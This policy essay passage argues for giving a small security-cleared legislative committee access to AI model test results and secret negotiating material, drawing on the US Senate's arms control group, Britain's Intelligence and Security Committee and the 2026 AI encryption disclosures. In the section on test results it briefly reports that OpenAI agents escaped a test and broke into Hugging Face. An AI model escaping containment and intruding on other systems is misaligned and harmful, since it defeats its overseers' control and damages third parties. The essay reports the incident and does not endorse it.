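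Senators set up the arms control group because they had left three nuclear treaties of the 1970s unratified, and the leaders of both parties did not want to be surprised again. Members travelled to Geneva, where American negotiators briefed them on the talks with the Soviet Union. The senators could meet Soviet diplomats but not bargain with them. In 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. The group probably helped, though President Reagan's support for the treaty made it easy for conservatives to vote yes. A similar group observed the Kyoto climate talks in 1997, but President Clinton never submitted the resulting protocol for fear that the Senate would reject it.

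The best case for this kind of access involves Sam Nunn, a member of the arms control group. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defence that would have allowed far more testing of space weapons. Senators demanded the classified negotiating records and eventually read them in a secure room. In 1987 Nunn concluded that the records did not support the administration, and he said so in public speeches that left out the classified detail. Congress then limited spending to tests that complied with the traditional reading. Nunn had the documents, his own expert staff and a vote on money, and he could state his conclusion without revealing his evidence.

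Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has had more trouble getting information. In 2007 it reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in extraordinary rendition, the secret transfer of terrorism suspects to countries where they risked torture. By 2018 it had seen far more material and counted 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations that others proposed. Even then, the government would not let it question many of the officers involved, and the committee closed its inquiry early. It sent its report on Russian interference to the prime minister in October 2019, but the report was not published until July 2020, after a general election. A committee that can see only what the agencies hand over may wrongly reassure the public, and its access to secrets makes the reassurance more convincing.

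### Who may see the results of model tests

In Britain, the United States and the EU, no law appears to give legislators a specific right to the test results of their AI institute. The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory basis, so no statute requires it to report to Parliament. It publishes a good deal but chooses what to publish. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The act makes what the Commission learns subject to confidentiality rules, and it contains no rule for passing the results of individual tests to the European Parliament.

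Legislators could try to get information through their general powers. A committee of the US Congress can subpoena an agency, and the GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records. In Britain, the final means of enforcing a request for information is a vote of the Commons. A Finnish committee can ask for information that any public authority holds on a matter within the committee's remit. Finland's parliament has the strongest right of the three, but it may have had the fewest results to request, because Finland was not among the ten founding members of the network of AI institutes.

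The executive has a serious argument against giving legislators a right to see test results. Developers can leave the British institute out of their testing, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5.1, and they might share less if every result went to a hundred politicians. Both the government and its parliament would then know less. This is a stronger reason to limit which legislators see the results, and in what form, than to withhold them from all legislators. The argument would mostly disappear if governments made access to models compulsory.

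Without the results, members rely on whoever is willing to talk. After OpenAI agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia were due to meet Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for colleagues with three outside experts, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). These steps were sensible, but none of them gave senators a right to see documents.

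### Who knew about the encryption weaknesses

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that, during the same summer, AI companies told the US executive that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's institute. The government asked the companies to pause this work, and the matter stayed secret for months.

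The public learned in stages that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). On 2 December the NSA called for faster upgrades to encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies, while a separate government statement denied any immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found such weaknesses. They had reported these promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

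The public does not know whether anyone told members of Congress before 2 December. American law requires the executive to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, so a few members may have known since the summer without being able to say so. The lack of any report of a briefing is weak evidence that none took place, because a properly confidential briefing would leave no public trace. Alternatively, officials may have told nobody because they did not regard a company's discovery as an intelligence activity.

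Other members evidently had to start from the public warnings. A House subcommittee arranged a hearing on AI and encryption for 10 December. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* notice lists four witnesses, from two cybersecurity companies, an industry coalition and a research institute, and none from the NSA, Anthropic or OpenAI. Members still could not find out which standards were affected. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has identified them, and that this has led to speculation.

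Congress needed this information for ordinary decisions. The GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found that none of 24 federal agencies had fully prepared to replace vulnerable encryption. The audit covered the threat from quantum computers able to break that encryption, which might arrive in the 2030s. A member deciding those agencies' funding would want to know that AI had made the problem more urgent.

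The secrecy also concealed the extent of government control over unreleased models. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the government handled the encryption problem smartly. In September, members of Congress were judging the White House accord as a set of voluntary promises. Unless someone had briefed them, they did not know how much the government was already controlling in secret, so they could not tell whether the promises added anything.

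Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that the civilian standards agency, not the NSA, should speak for the government. That would improve public understanding, but the executive would still not have to answer to anyone for its decisions unless some legislators could also see the secret material.

### A small committee with clearance

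A workable version would use features of the arrangements that did best. For example, a parliament could create a committee of nine members. The parties would choose their own members, and an opposition member would be the chair. The committee would employ two specialists with security clearance, one in AI testing and one in negotiations.

The government gives this committee its draft instructions and each new negotiating text when its delegation receives them. The AI institute gives it a list of every model it has tested, with dates, and the committee can ask for any result. A standard form would be enough if it stated what the institute tested, how many attempts it made, how often the model succeeded and what the institute advised. Members don't need the test methods. In the encryption case, they would have needed to know which standards were weak, how soon that might matter and what the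 government had asked the companies to do, but not how to carry out the attack.

The committee then publishes a short summary before the government endorses a text, and a fuller one afterwards. The government can ask the committee to remove particular passages, but, as in Finland, the committee decides whether to do so. It also states how many passages it removed.

#### Leaks

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, and 100 officials already know it, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 39 per cent. Telling a committee of nine members and two staff raises that to about 43 per cent, while telling all 650 members of the House of Commons instead raises it to about 98 per cent. The numbers are invented, and politicians may leak more than officials do, but the example illustrates why a small committee is much safer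 than a reading room open to every member, and why most of the risk with a small committee exists before any legislator is told.

A leaked summary of test results would embarrass a company, but it would contain no methods and so would not help a criminal much. If the government's fallback position leaked, it could seriously damage the talks, so the government might reasonably give legislators numbered paper copies and collect them at the end of the meeting.

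#### Capture

British experience suggests that the executive can capture a committee through its appointments and staffing. The prime minister nominates the members of the Intelligence and Security Committee, and in 2023 the committee complained that its staff depended on the Cabinet Office, a department it was supposed to oversee. Letting the parties choose the members and parliament employ the staff would remove both problems.

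The rendition inquiry points to a harder problem, since a committee cannot ask for a document it does not know exists. The list of tests is meant to deal with this. If the list shows that the institute tested a model in May and the minister never mentioned the test, members know what to ask for. National auditors could check a sample of the institute's files against the list once a year. These measures would still miss anything an ally's institute refuses to let the government share, and the committee should say so in its reports.

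Members may also come to enjoy being insiders and stop asking awkward questions. Replacing a third of the members each year would help a little, but it would also leave the group with less experience.

#### Members who may not speak

In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, learned about a secret warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president by hand that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was barred from consulting staff. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope. Because he had been told, the government could later claim that Congress had known about the programme.

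Specialist staff would have solved part of Rockefeller's problem. To solve the rest, the committee needs something it can say in public without giving its reasons. For any AI commitment, it could publish one sentence stating whether the evidence it has seen supports the minister's account. Two dissenting members should be able to add their own sentence, so that a governing majority cannot silence the opposition. Nunn's speeches worked in much the same way, and they carried weight because Congress could then use its control over funding.

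A committee with security clearance can advise the rest of the chamber on how to vote, but it should not vote for them. In *Application in Organstreit proceedings regarding the Bundestag’s right of participation/EFSF* (2012), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld a challenge by two members of the Bundestag to a law that moved decisions on euro rescue funds to a nine-member panel. The court accepted the panel only for certain purchases of government bonds, where secrecy was essential.

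The public summary is the part most likely to fail, because the executive can delay it. The GAO gave Congress a restricted version of its report on quantum computing in September 2025. Preparing the public version with the White House cyber office took until September 2026, and the weaknesses in encryption became known in the meantime. A minister could bury a summary of a summit text by delaying it for only a few weeks. The committee's rules should let it publish the summary after ten working days unless the government names the passage it objects to and the harm that publishing it would cause.
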